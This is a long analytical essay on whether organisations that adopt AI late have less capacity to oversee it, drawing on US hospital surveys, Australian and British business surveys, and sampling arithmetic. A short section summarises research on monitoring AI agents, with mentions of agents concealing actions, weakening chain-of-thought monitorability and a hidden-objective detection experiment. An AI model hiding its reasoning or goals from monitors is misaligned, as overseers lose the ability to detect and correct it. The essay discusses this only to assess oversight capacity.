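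The firm needs records to find the cause. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends that organisations keep records of inputs, outputs, model versions, system settings, alerts and failures for a set period, and protect them from alteration. The model version is easy to overlook, but without it the agency can't tell whether the wrong bank details came from its own instructions or from an update the vendor made that week.

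Many organisations seem to have no clear plan for acting on what their monitoring finds. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly, and one asked who could act on a finding. These anonymous remarks came from people who already care about monitoring, so they can't show how common the problem is, but the ISACA poll on switching off AI systems suggests it is common among organisations in general.

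### Ability, access and written policy

A firm with excellent staff still can't check what its vendor neither records nor shows. For example, a recruitment company with a good data team might buy a tool that ranks job applicants, then notice that older applicants have ranked lower since March. The tool sends each CV to another company's AI model, but its logs contain only the final scores. The vendor may have switched models or reworded its instructions to the model, or the applicants may have changed. The team is skilled enough to work out the cause, but it would need fuller records to do so.

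*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a checklist for LLM-based recruitment products under the EU's AI Act. It covers whether the logs record each request to an outside AI component, the response and the version that produced it, and who may read, search or export the logs. The vendor has to build in the logging and access controls, and a deployer can't later recover information that was never recorded.

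How much a customer can see of its own AI use sometimes depends on which plan it pays for. According to Anthropic's help pages, its Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software retrieve records, is available to Enterprise plan and Claude Platform customers. For Enterprise customers, the records include the content of Cowork sessions, including prompts, responses and the agent's tool use. Anthropic says a separate audit log covers the past 180 days and identifies chats without their titles or content, which the customer's primary owner can export another way. The developer blog post *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, from codenote, quotes Anthropic's help centre as saying that only Enterprise organisations get audit logs. If so, a small firm on the lower-tier Team plan would need another way to see who submitted what, and when.

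Large customers have gaps in their records too. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the session records as a beta that leaves out, among other things, sessions run through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that gets Claude through one of these services would need another source of records, though it probably has engineers who could build one.

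Hardly any deployer can inspect the model's internals. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The bank normally has no more access to training data than the agency does. This weakens premise 2 somewhat, because poor access makes oversight harder for early and late adopters alike.

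The opposite case, where a firm has access but not ability, is probably common too. A firm can pay for complete records and never open them. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that even these records don't cover everything, because some staff who have an approved AI tool still put some questions to a personal account.

A written policy doesn't show that a firm has the ability or access it needs to oversee AI. The agency could download a template that requires a manager to review the agent's work every week, even if the manager has no time to do it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends demonstrating readiness with records such as test results, decision logs and incident reports, rather than policy statements alone. It also advises scoring each area separately, because a good average can hide a serious weakness, such as no access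 to the vendor's documentation.

Hussein and colleagues apply a stricter version of this idea. They place hospitals on five levels of readiness, and a hospital's weakest area determines its level. A hospital that has a governance committee and has tested its models thoroughly stays at level 2 if it doesn't monitor them in use. This fits the multiplication above, where one factor close to zero brings c close to zero.

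Asking firms in a survey whether they have an AI policy is a weak way to measure their capacity to oversee AI. The answers probably overstate the capacity of large firms, which write policies routinely, and understate that of small firms where the owner reads every email an AI agent sends.

### Why capacity grows with size

Part of the cost of oversight is the same however many people use the system. Someone has to learn how the product fails, set up the logs, write the tests and prepare a plan for switching it off. Suppose this costs £60,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist and some software. That is £3,000 per employee in a firm of 20 people, but £12 per employee in a firm of 5,000.

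The illustration somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a firm of 5,000 uses AI in more places and would spend more than £60,000, while a firm of 20 doesn't need a full-time specialist. But the large firm would have to spend 250 times as much as the small one to match its cost per employee. If the small firm bought a tenth of the service for £6,000, it would still pay £300 per employee, 25 times as much as the large firm. In practice it would probably spend nothing and rely on the vendor.

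Hussein and colleagues' levels show what this looks like in hospitals. At level 1, a small practice has basic IT and clinical staff who are comfortable with computers. It relies on vendors' claims and certifications, and learns about faults when a user complains. Level 3, their target for community and regional health systems, requires a data science team, a central data warehouse and dedicated AI staff. The levels propose what hospitals of different sizes should aim for, so they don't show that small hospitals do worse. Hussein and colleagues also found that existing guidance was mostly written for large academic health systems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal capacity for governance as one of four gaps in US hospital regulation. Among hospitals in general, only two-thirds assess their predictive models for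 accuracy, according to figures Hussein and colleagues cite.

Money wouldn't remove the other difficulty, which is that small firms see too few cases. Suppose that one interaction in 1,000 goes badly wrong and the office manager reads 200 of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one bad case is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If an AI agent fails in one of every 1,000 interactions, a manager who reads 200 of them has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably but mistakenly feel reassured. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires reading about 3,000 interactions. That number depends on how rare the failures are and hardly at all on the size of the firm. A bank whose agent handles a million interactions a month would need to read only 0.3% of one month's interactions. An agency with 1,000 a month would have to read every interaction for three months, which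 would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

The manager can improve these odds by reading the riskiest messages first, such as those about money, and tenants' complaints will reveal some failures anyway. Both help most with failures that somebody expected or notices. If the agent wrongly summarises a reference as poor, an applicant may lose a flat without anyone complaining.

It is even harder to notice that a system is slowly getting worse. Imagine a clinic that uses a model to flag a disease on scans. The model's sensitivity, meaning the share of true cases it flags, falls from 80% to 65%. The clinic wants to compare two periods and be reasonably sure that any difference isn't chance. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). The number of true cases it needs in each period is roughly

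n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

A clinic that sees five true cases a month needs 27 months for each period, or four and a half years for the whole comparison. The vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. A hospital with 100 cases a month needs about six weeks per period. Even if the two have equally good doctors, the same software and the same willingness to check, only the hospital can finish the comparison in time to act on the result.

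Larger failures take fewer cases to detect. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 50%, the clinic would need only about 36 cases per period, or about seven months' worth. It could also save time by comparing its own cases with a figure established elsewhere. If it took the 80% as certain, it would need only about 63 cases, a little over a year's worth. But the vendor may have measured that 80% on younger patients or with better scanners, and the clinic might then mistake a difference in patients or equipment for a fault in the model. Or it could pool cases with other clinics through a shared service or the vendor's own monitoring. Twenty-seven such clinics would together collect 135 cases in a month, provided that they used the same version of the model on similar patients.

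All of these obstacles come from being small. A large hospital that adopts the model five years after everyone else still has 100 cases a month and can spread the fixed costs over thousands of staff. It may lack experience, but it could gain that faster than the clinic could find more patients. The calculations therefore support premise 2 for small late adopters but provide almost no evidence about large ones.

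### When the best-resourced firms also fall short

Money, staff and data don't guarantee good monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI has access to everything about its models and employs some of the people who know most about them. The difference in c between the best and worst overseers may therefore be smaller than the difference in their budgets.

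Monitoring is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports on UK AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One such property is that models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI model can read this text and raise an alarm if the agent is planning something it shouldn't. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect this to work less well as models become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Better base models can solve more problems without writing anything down, and some kinds of later training give models more control over what their written reasoning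 contains. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AI monitors typically review both an agent's actions and its reasoning text, so if the text becomes less informative they will have to rely more on the actions.

At first this seems to affect the most capable overseers most. If an agent's chain of thought becomes less informative, a bank or an AI developer loses a method it was using, while the lettings agency, which has never read its agent's chain of thought, loses nothing directly. The agent's reasoning hardly matters for most of the agency's problems anyway. If the agent closes a repair request while the boiler is still broken, the tenant has no heating, whatever the agent's reasoning was. The weakening methods matter most when an agent conceals what it is doing or reaches its goal in a way nobody thought to forbid.

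Rising costs could still widen the gap. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly, so a firm that wants to replace the old methods will probably need more expertise than before. If the cost of competent monitoring rose from £60,000 to £120,000 a year, the firm of 5,000 would pay another £12 per employee and the firm of 20 another £3,000. Some mid-sized firms that can barely afford to monitor their own agents today would presumably stop.

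UK AISI tested models, not the organisations that deploy them, so its results can't show which effect is larger. Most likely, oversight will become more demanding for every firm and the gap will widen mainly between large firms and the mid-sized ones that try to keep up with them. Very small firms depend on the developer and the vendor to do this kind of monitoring for them, so they also lose protection if those companies catch less, and they are unlikely to know it.

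## Hospitals, where the claim can be tested most directly

US hospitals are the best place to test premises 1 and 2. In one national survey, the same hospitals report whether they use AI and whether they check it on their own patients, and researchers can match the answers to each hospital's size, ownership and finances. Hospitals have also used predictive AI for decades to estimate things like a patient's risk of falling or of missing an appointment, while generative AI, which writes notes and messages, only began to spread after late 2022. Researchers can therefore test whether the hospitals that were slow to adopt generative AI had been worse at checking predictive AI.

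### What the survey measures

Each year the American Hospital Association sends the chief executives of US hospitals a questionnaire about information technology and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's systems fill it in. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 2,253 of 4,376 nonfederal general hospitals replied in 2024. This response rate of 51.5% is about five times the rate for the Census Bureau's AI questions.

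The hospitals that didn't reply to the survey are a particular problem for this test. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that these hospitals were more likely to be small, rural and outside any hospital system. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that seldom answer. If a certain kind of rural hospital had one chance in four of replying, each reply would count as four hospitals. The correction works only if the rural hospitals that replied resemble those that didn't. A hospital with nobody free to fill in an IT survey probably has nobody free to test an AI model either, so the survey may well make the weakest hospitals look better at overseeing AI than they are.

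The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks hospitals what share of their predictive models have been evaluated for accuracy, what share for bias (whether the model works worse for some groups of patients), and what share after going into use. The evaluation has to use data from "your hospital or health system". A 20-bed hospital that belongs to a chain could therefore count a model as evaluated if head office had tested it on patients in a city 200 miles away. That test is useful to the small hospital, but it could miss a fault that affects only the hospital's own patients.

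Nobody verifies the hospitals' survey answers. "Evaluated" could mean a statistician's study of 10,000 patients or a manager's look at 20 charts, and a hospital may prefer to say yes. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy and 15% did not know, which leaves only about 3% that said they had checked none. So most hospitals that don't report thorough checking either say they checked some models or don't know.

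Huang and colleagues similarly found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump that large in one year is probably partly due to how the survey collected the answers. Still, if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT can't say who built a model, the hospital will have trouble getting the model's documentation.

### Independent hospitals and hospital systems

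The widest gap in checking is between independent hospitals and those that belong to a system, meaning a group of hospitals under common ownership or management. The table gives federal figures from the survey. "Checked" means the hospital reported checking most or all of its predictive models.

| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
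| Use predictive AI | 31% | 37% | 81% | 86% |
| Checked for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Checked for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Monitored after launch | not asked | 38% | not asked | 62% |

The percentages for checking must be shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI, since 41% of all independent hospitals can't have checked their models when only 37% had any. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 used predictive AI in 2024. About 15 of those had checked most of their models for accuracy, and 22 had not. Of every 100 hospitals in systems, 86 used predictive AI. About 65 of those had checked most of their models, and 21 had not.

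Independent hospitals check their predictive AI less than hospitals in systems do, but a much smaller share of them use any. An independent hospital is therefore about as likely as one in a system to have predictive AI that is mostly unchecked. Because hospitals in systems outnumber independent ones by more than two to one, they make up about two-thirds of all hospitals whose models are mostly unchecked.

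The argument concerns the risk of each use, though, and on that measure independent hospitals look worse. Their low rate of adoption currently limits the consequences. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 use predictive AI and 22 have mostly unchecked models. If the other 63 adopted it and checked it as rarely as the 37 do now, the number with mostly unchecked models would rise to 59.

The gap also grew between the two surveys, from 22 percentage points to 35 for accuracy and from 16 to 31 for bias, almost entirely because hospitals in systems checked more. The three-point fall among independent hospitals means little because the 2024 sample included only about 170 that used models. Some of these were new users, which may have checked less and pulled the average down, but the published figures don't separate them from experienced users.

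A hospital's size matters much less than whether it belongs to a hospital system. In 2023, 61% of small hospitals (fewer than 100 beds) with predictive AI had checked most of it for accuracy, against 65% of large ones (400 beds or more). By 2024 the figures were 65% and 74%. A small hospital in a system can share a data team and a pool of patients. An independent hospital has to rely on its own, so it more closely resembles a small firm that oversees AI alone.

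### Money and in-house skill

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the first national study of these questions in *Health Affairs*, using the 2023 survey. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of those users had checked the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals that had higher profit margins or had developed models themselves were more likely to have checked.

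Nong and colleagues attributed the second result to the similar skills needed for building and checking models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. To build a model, a hospital needs people who can extract patient records, define an outcome and measure errors. The same people can check a bought model at little extra cost. About 54% of hospitals with predictive AI used some models of their own, while 24% relied entirely on the company that supplied their electronic health records.

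A hospital that builds a model on its own patients has already learned a good deal about how the model works there. A hospital that buys a model built on other patients has not, so it has more reason to test the model, but it is less likely to do so. Nong told McDill that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients.

Premise 1 gets fairly direct support here, because hospitals that lacked money were also less likely to use the models at all. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong described them as choosing between using tools they can't validate and going without whatever benefit AI might bring. A hospital that goes without for this reason adopts late because it recognises that it couldn't oversee the AI. It may be no better equipped when it does adopt, but it is at least aware of the problem.

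But money doesn't guarantee good oversight. Before the national study, Nong interviewed people at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-resourced hospitals in the country. Their oversight ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool that used AI to a single person who decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described considering equity in how they governed AI, and Nong found no consistent requirement to test for bias.

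Hospitals also check some uses of AI more than others. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals predicting inpatients' risks were the most likely to test their models, ahead of those using AI for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong told Tradeoffs that she worried more about administrative models than clinical ones, which regulators and hospital lawyers already oversee. For example, a hospital might double-book patients whom a model expects to miss their appointments, and those who do turn up might then get only five minutes with a doctor.

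### Whether the last to adopt check least

Comparing independent hospitals with systems says something about resources but only indirectly about lateness. Everson and colleagues addressed lateness itself, using the 2024 answers of 2,174 hospitals. They asked whether each hospital used generative AI built into its electronic health records, and adapted Rogers's categories to form three groups:

- **Early adopters** (31.5%) already used it.
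- **Fast followers** (24.7%) planned to use it within a year.
- **Delayed adopters** (43.7%) had later plans, no plans, or didn't know. Most of them had no plans.

They then compared how thoroughly the hospitals in each group checked their *predictive* AI. This tests premise 2 well because hospitals that had not yet bought generative AI could still have a record of overseeing something similar. That record is an imperfect guide because the skills only partly carry over. A team that can measure how many sepsis cases a model misses may not know how to judge whether an AI-written summary leaves out something important.

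For each level of checking, the paper gives the share of hospitals in each adoption group. Testing premise 2 requires the share of each adoption group at each level of checking, which can be calculated from those figures. Among hospitals with predictive models, 32.6% did none of the three kinds of check on most of their models, and 28.2% of those were early adopters. Early adopters that did none of the checks were therefore 9.2% of all hospitals with predictive models (32.6% × 28.2%). Early adopters made up 40.0% of these hospitals, so 23% of early adopters did none of the checks (9.2 ÷ 40.0). The same steps give the rest of the table.

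| Kinds of check done on most or all predictive models | Early adopters | Fast followers | Delayed adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 22% | 55% |
| One or two | 30% | 14% | 15% |
| All three | 47% | 64% | 30% |

Delayed adopters had by far the weakest oversight. More than half did none of the checks on most of their models, compared with fewer than a quarter in each of the other groups. This is the most direct support for premise 2 in the hospital data.

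But the most thorough hospitals were the fast followers. The share doing all three checks was 17 points lower among early adopters than among fast followers, so oversight did not simply decline with lateness. According to the paper's discussion, hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, which could give the impression that late hospitals are the careful ones. But this is true only when early adopters are compared with fast followers. Early adopters checked far more than delayed adopters did.

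The table also leaves out hospitals without predictive models. Based on the paper's figures, those were about 46% of delayed adopters, 10% of fast followers and 3% of early adopters. Nearly half of the delayed group therefore had no record of checking AI. They would start without practice, though they might still be careful.

### What survives statistical adjustment

Hospitals that check their models differ from others in many ways, so Everson and colleagues also estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. Both parts of the pattern remained. Hospitals that did one kind of check were 23 percentage points more likely than those that did none to be early adopters or fast followers rather than delayed adopters (95% confidence interval 15 to 32). Among hospitals that had adopted or were about to, those that did all three kinds were 12 percentage points less likely to have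 adopted already than those that did only one (4.5 to 20).

The paper suggests that fast followers are two groups. Some have little experience of evaluating AI, while others have the skill to adopt it but want better evidence first. The second group resembles the accountancy practice that tried an agent on last year's invoices before buying it. Thorough checking may also delay adoption. A hospital whose committee has to approve every model will install a new one later than a hospital that can simply switch it on, even if both want it equally.

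A few hospital companies could account for part of the result. For-profit hospitals were about 28% of fast followers but only 3% of early adopters, and they report more checking than any other ownership type. In 2024, 83% of those with predictive AI had checked most of it for accuracy, and the same share had checked for bias. The match suggests that some large chains have one policy for all their hospitals. The adjustment for ownership deals with some of this, but 50 hospitals following one head-office decision provide much less evidence than 50 hospitals deciding separately.

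Adjustment makes a much bigger difference for independent hospitals. Before it, 31% of them were early adopters or fast followers, compared with 68% of hospitals in systems. Adjustment reduced the gap to two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Rural location and small size also made no clear difference after adjustment. Everson and colleagues think this is because these traits tend to occur with two others that matter more, experience with predictive AI and the company that supplies the hospital's records system.

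Being independent may still have an effect. A hospital may lack experience with predictive AI because it is independent and can't afford a data team. If so, holding experience constant hides part of the disadvantage. The adjusted figures are therefore better for studying how independent hospitals fall behind than for deciding whether they do.

Hospitals' finances still had a modest effect. The 20% of hospitals with the highest operating margins were about five percentage points more likely to be early adopters or fast followers. The 20% with the largest share of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were about five percentage points less likely. Both differences are much smaller than the one associated with the records vendor.

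### Waiting for the vendor

An electronic health records system holds a hospital's notes, test results, prescriptions and appointments. Replacing one is expensive and disruptive, so hospitals tend to keep the one they have. When the vendor adds AI to the system, the hospital can often use it without buying or connecting anything else.

In 2024, 49% of hospitals using Epic were early adopters of generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's customers, 14% of Meditech's and 3% of CPSI/Evident's. Among CPSI/Evident's customers, 91% were delayed adopters. Epic is also the largest electronic health record vendor, so its customers made up about 81% of all early adopters, compared with 29% of delayed ones. With other traits held constant, Epic's customers were 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to be early adopters or fast followers.

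Among early adopters and fast followers, hospitals that used predictive models from their records vendor were also 22 percentage points more likely to have already adopted generative AI than those that got their models elsewhere. Everson and colleagues conclude that a hospital's vendor and its money to buy AI tools may drive adoption more than its ability to evaluate them.

Hospitals can therefore also be late for a reason that has little to do with their competence, caution or interest in AI. Two hospitals might have equally good staff and want the same tool, but one gets it in an update in 2024 while the other waits until 2026 because its vendor has nothing to offer before then. The early hospital may not have made much of a decision. Where this happens, the date of adoption is a poor guide to oversight capacity, which weakens premise 1.

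Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% of Epic's customers had checked most of it for accuracy in 2024, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers. Richer hospitals may be more likely to choose Epic, or Epic may make checking easier. If Epic does make checking easier, a vendor could improve oversight at hundreds of hospitals at once, including some that would never have built the capacity themselves.

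### The newcomers of 2025

Generative AI then spread much faster than hospitals had planned. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. That figure includes tools outside the records system, which the 2024 figure of 31.5% left out. By the 2024 definition, use still almost doubled, to 61%.

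If every early adopter had kept its generative AI and every fast follower had carried out its plan, the total would have been 56%. The actual total was five points higher, which suggests that some delayed adopters moved sooner than they expected. Others probably did too, using tools outside the records system. So the delayed adopters, who had the weakest record of checking AI, were already starting to use generative AI within a year or so.

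Use of predictive AI inside the records system, by contrast, seems to have fallen from 71% to 57%. At least part of the drop is probably due to a difference in denominators, since the 71% leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 57% includes them as non-users.

Critical access hospitals have 25 beds or fewer and are mostly in remote areas. Richwine and colleagues found that these hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but only three points less likely to use generative AI. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as eight points. Comparing similar hospitals also leaves out the effect of other traits that go with adoption, several of which a typical critical access hospital lacks. Hospitals that belonged to a system were 16 points more likely to use generative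 AI, and Epic customers were 20 points more likely.

Chen and Yan (2026), in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, analysed the 2025 survey separately and also found that system membership was strongly associated with use. In their main results, rural and urban hospitals did not differ significantly. Under a broader definition of use, rural hospitals used generative AI for about half a function fewer than urban hospitals, out of eight functions. The old rural-urban divide may be closing for generative AI, though perhaps more in whether hospitals have it than in how much they use it.

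The main reason is probably the type of product. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. It needs little of the well-organised patient data that predictive models depend on. It is also easier to oversee, because the doctor was in the room, reads the draft and can correct it before it enters the record. A small hospital without a data team can therefore catch many individual mistakes, but it can't easily notice a pattern, such as notes that more often leave out symptoms when the patient has a strong accent.

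Some of the new users have no experience with any other AI. In 2025, 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, or about one in six of those using generative AI. In 2024, about one in 30 hospitals using generative AI had no predictive AI, although that figure counted only generative AI inside the records system. If hospitals learn to oversee AI by checking predictive models, a growing share of generative AI users have not had that practice.

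Public money may speed this up. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that the federal government's $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program is set to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence on whether such tools improve access to care or patients' health there. A subsidy that lowers the price of AI will draw in hospitals that still can't check it, unless some of the money pays for checking. In *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026), an Oklahoma researcher argues for investing in facilities that lack the funds to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

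Money alone may not be enough for rural hospitals to evaluate predictive models well, because hiring a good analyst would not give them more patients. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2026), a review of the research, found that sparse and poor-quality data made evaluations of these models less robust in rural areas.

It is still unclear whether the hospitals that adopted in 2025 check their generative AI. The 2025 survey included a question about what share of these tools hospitals had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias and after launch, but neither Richwine and colleagues nor Chen and Yan report the answers. The American Hospital Association's (2026) questionnaire repeats the question and adds AI agents to the list of tools a hospital might use, but has no separate question about evaluating them. The most useful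 comparison would be between the 12% of hospitals that use only generative AI and those that already had predictive models. If the newcomers check their tools about as often as the others, the weak record of delayed adopters in 2024 would be a poor guide to how they behave once they adopt.

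## What surveys of other firms show by size and by experience

Hospitals are closely regulated, and many get their AI from the same supplier, so the pattern among them may not apply to a furniture maker or an accountancy practice. If it is general, firms that adopted AI late should have fewer checks on it, and independent firms should oversee it less well than those backed by a larger organisation. Surveys of other firms can test this only roughly, because few cover both when a firm started using AI and how the firm oversees it.

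The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), by the research company Fifth Quadrant, is one that does. Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 organisations in April and May 2025, with sponsorship from the Australian government. All either used AI or were introducing it, and all had at least 20 employees, so the twelve-person lettings agency would have been too small to take part.

### Experience and size in the Australian index

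The index lists 45 practices, such as testing models regularly and setting up a committee on AI risk. A firm gets two points for each practice it has in place and one for each it plans to introduce. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices into five areas, such as fairness and safety, and scales each area to 20 points. The average total was 43 out of 100.

| | Firms | Average score | Scored 50 or more |
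|---|---|---|---|
| Under four years of AI use | 276 | 42 | 30% |
| Four years or more | 75 | 54 | 61% |
| 20 to 99 employees | 97 | 40 | 28% |
| 1,000 or more employees | 107 | 47 | 45% |

Experience makes more difference than size here, at 12 points against 7. But large firms also started earlier. Among AI users, 35% of the largest firms had at least four years' experience, compared with 12% of the smallest. If four years of use is worth 12 points to a firm of any size, this head start accounts for

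(0.35 − 0.12) × 12 ≈ 2.8 points

of the 7-point gap by size. Size explains much less of the gap by experience. If each firm simply scored the average for its size, the experienced firms would lead by only about 1.5 points, so more than ten of the 12 points would remain.

Chance could still account for some of this. Only 75 firms had long experience, and scores varied widely. The spread of firms across the index's four bands suggests a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. In a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7 to 17 points for experience and 1 to 13 for size. These ranges overlap, so it's unclear from the survey which matters more. The survey also provides almost no evidence about small firms with long experience, because only about nine of the 75 had fewer than 100 employees.

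A firm with four years' experience in spring 2025 had started using AI by spring 2021, well before ChatGPT, when that usually meant predictive models, which need data staff to set up. The 12 points could come from what these firms have learned since, or from the kind of firm they already were. Both explanations support premise 2 for now, but they lead to different forecasts. If firms learn by using AI, one that starts in 2027 should oversee it much better by 2031, but if the early firms always had data teams and good managers, later ones may never catch up.

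The index can't separate these explanations because it doesn't follow the same firms over time. Its average fell by one point between 2024 and 2025, though new users joining the sample could hide improvement among existing ones. The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports a much faster change, from 37% of organisations assessing the security of their AI tools in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Some of that rise may have occurred because different organisations answered each year. The 64% includes the 24% of organisations that assess a tool only once.

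The index also can't show whether Australia has firms like the hospitals that were about to adopt generative AI and checked their existing models most thoroughly. It divides firms into only two experience groups, so the average for those with less than four years' use would hide any careful late adopters.

### Why a low score can be misleading

Because plans earn points, a firm that planned all 45 practices but had started none would score 50, enough to enter the index's "Implementing" band. Plans don't seem to explain the gap by size, however. The smallest firms had 13 practices in place on average and the largest had 16. If every practice counts equally, those are worth 29 and 36 points, so plans added about 11 points to each group's score. The gap by size is therefore three practices out of 45, which is less than one might expect between a firm of 50 people and one of 5,000. Fifth Quadrant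 gives no similar count by experience, so plans may account for part of the 12-point gap by experience.

A firm with more AI also has more reason to have safeguards. The 45 practices include choosing fairness metrics and giving people a way to challenge an AI system's decisions, and a firm that uses AI only to draft advertisements needs neither. Fifth Quadrant gave each firm using AI a risk score, with one point for each of ten uses, including recruitment, AI agents and prices that vary with a customer's past behaviour. Firms scoring below 2 averaged 34 on the index, while those scoring 6 or more averaged 58. This 24-point gap is twice the 12-point gap by experience. The higher-risk firms were more likely to have long experience (32% against 15%), but that difference accounts for only about two of the 24 points.

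A low score may therefore mean that a firm has little to oversee, in which case it isn't evidence for premise 2. But even among the riskiest users, only 49% tested their AI regularly, compared with 25% of the least risky. The 24-point gap could also arise because some people who fill in online surveys say yes to nearly everything, and so would report both many risky uses and many safeguards.

The smallest firms were about as likely as firms overall to have one of the practices closest to oversight. Of the smallest firms, 39% had a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions, compared with 37% of all firms. The most common practice at the largest firms was documenting how they developed their AI, which 57% did. Some of the gap by size may therefore be in documentation. Leaver (2026), in the National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights*, similarly reports that about half of small and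 medium-sized Australian firms that use AI check its output before it affects customers. Far fewer tell customers about the AI or give them a formal way to complain.

### Confidence without the controls

In the 2025 index, 58% of organisations gave themselves at least 8 out of 10 for human control over their AI, but only 23% had specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. Fifth Quadrant presents this 35-point difference as the largest gap between confidence and practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because the confidence question asked about ways for people to intervene, which 37% of organisations had. Even so, at least 21% were highly confident in their human control but had no way for people to intervene. For testing and monitoring, the index reports a gap of 33 points, but its figures imply 20 to 25.

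The least common of the 45 practices was assessing a vendor's claims about performance. Only 21% of organisations had done this, although more than two-thirds used AI from outside vendors. Even in the top band, the figure was 50%. Assessing these claims may be the most important of the practices for a late adopter that buys its AI ready-made.

A follow-up, Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, reports on nearly 250 organisations that chose to assess themselves with an online version of the index. They averaged 44, close to the earlier 43, which Fifth Quadrant takes as a sign that the figure describes the country fairly. But scores were more spread out in the follow-up, with 31% of organisations in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the original survey.

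The follow-up organisations had done more to set up governance than to control running systems. While 45% had a committee on AI risk or governance, only 20% had robust processes for detecting problems in live systems, such as a model becoming less accurate as conditions change. Only 17% had oversight suited to autonomous systems. The organisations rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10. Fifth Quadrant doesn't split these results by size or experience, so they don't show whether late adopters do worse on these measures.

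Fifth Quadrant also sells help with responsible AI, so it benefits if most organisations appear to need it, which is a reason to give little weight to how low the scores are. The differences between groups are somewhat more trustworthy, because the company gains little whether new users score worse or better than small organisations.

### What British cyber security figures add

Britain has better data on very small firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) used a random sample of 2,112 businesses, more than half of which had fewer than ten employees. About 31% of businesses used AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it. Of that 31%, 24% had practices for managing AI's security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans.

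The 24% probably understates the share of AI users with such practices. About a third of the group were still adopting or considering AI, and may have had nothing to protect yet. If none of that third had such practices, the rate among users would be about 35% (24 × 31 ÷ 21).

The published report doesn't break down the AI figure by size, but it does so for several measures of general cyber security.

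| Share of UK businesses that have | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal incident response plan | 21% | not given | 57% | 76% |
| Reviewed risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Trained staff on cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| An outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

These differences are much larger than the Australian ones. A large business is nearly four times as likely as a micro business (one with fewer than ten employees) to have an incident plan, and four times as likely to review its suppliers. One reason is that the British survey includes micro businesses, while the Australian index includes only businesses with at least 20 employees. Another is that the British figures cover all businesses, including many with no AI and few computers.

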